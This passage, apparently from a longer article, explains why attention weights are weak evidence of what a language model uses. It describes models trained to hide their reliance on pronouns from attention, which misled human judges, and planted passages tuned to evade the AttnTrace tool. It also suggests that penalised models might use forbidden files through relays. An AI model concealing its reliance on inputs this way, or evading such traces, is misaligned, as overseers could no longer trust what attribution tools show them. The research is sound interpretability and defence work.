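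The blocking starts only when the model begins to write. The question comes after the document, so its tokens have already attended to the whole document by then. In one run, the model labelled 50 reviews while nearly all of their text was blocked. Ho and colleagues suspect that the unblocked tokens carried some information about the blocked ones, but they found no evidence that the model used any of it in that run, and its labels appear to have been guesses. Their system also doesn't block anything in the other layers. In Qwen-3.6-27B, those are linear layers whose state has already taken in the whole document, so a tag that marks a segment as ignored doesn't establish that the model is ignoring it.

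### Attention trained to mislead

All of this assumes that nobody has tried to make the attention weights misleading. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still using them. In one task, the models labelled biographies as male or female, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. For the transformer BERT, the training reduced average attention on pronouns from 80.8 percent to less than 0.001 percent, while accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent. Models trained on the same biographies without pronouns reached at most about 73 percent accuracy, so BERT must have been using the pronouns.

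The altered weights also misled people. Three graduate students saw biographies that a model had classified as a physician's or a surgeon's, with the heavily weighted words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when the model used ordinary attention and none when it used the altered attention, although the altered model also used gender. The 66 percent may not be right either, since a model trained without the gendered words was still about 93 percent accurate.

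Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to zero in an altered recurrent network, which still labelled over 99 percent of the biographies correctly because neighbouring positions carried the information. The same change reduced accuracy to about 50 percent in a simpler network that couldn't pass information between words. In that network, longer pronoun vectors had compensated for the low attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for vector length could reveal this.

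The researchers deliberately altered the attention of small models trained for one task, so the result doesn't suggest that attention in language models is normally misleading in this way. But a developer could accidentally produce a similar result by penalising a model during training for attending to forbidden files. The model might learn to use the files through relays instead, and low attention on them would then no longer be evidence of compliance.

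Wang and colleagues tested a weaker kind of manipulation, in which an attacker controls a passage but not the model's training. They tuned planted text to produce a chosen answer while attracting little attention. Whenever the attack succeeded, AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first. When an instruction was spread over four separate passages, its top five included only 77 to 87 percent of the planted text, depending on the dataset. Neither experiment shows whether AttnTrace would work on a model trained to mislead it. Running the trace on a substitute model would avoid the altered weights but would show the substitute's attention, not that of the model under investigation.

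Removal tests don't share this weakness. If the pronouns determine the label, deleting them makes the altered model fail, whatever its attention weights. An attacker can still defeat a test that deletes only one passage by planting several copies of it. A developer could also train a model to give the same answer without a forbidden file, for instance by teaching it the file's contents. The removal test would then correctly show that the answer didn't depend on the file being in the prompt, but the company that owns the file would still have reason to object.
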